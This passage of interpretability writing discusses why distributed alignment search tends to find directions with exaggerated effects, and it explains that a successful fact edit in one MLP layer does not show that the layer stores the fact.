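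DAS often finds directions with such large effects because its usual training objective rewards them. In one small model that completed movie reviews, a learned direction moved the output three times as far as copying the whole final state. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of copying the whole state, and most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. Makelov and colleagues also trained their directions to change the names' scores as much as possible. This may be why even their direction in the residual stream has a larger effect than patching the whole stream (140.7% versus 123.6%).

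Successful control is enough for someone who only wants to change what a model does. For example, researchers can edit a fact in a language model by making a small change to the weights of one MLP layer. Earlier work found that this succeeds even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, and Makelov and colleagues explain that such an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway. An edit that makes the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome therefore doesn't show that the edited layer stored "Paris".
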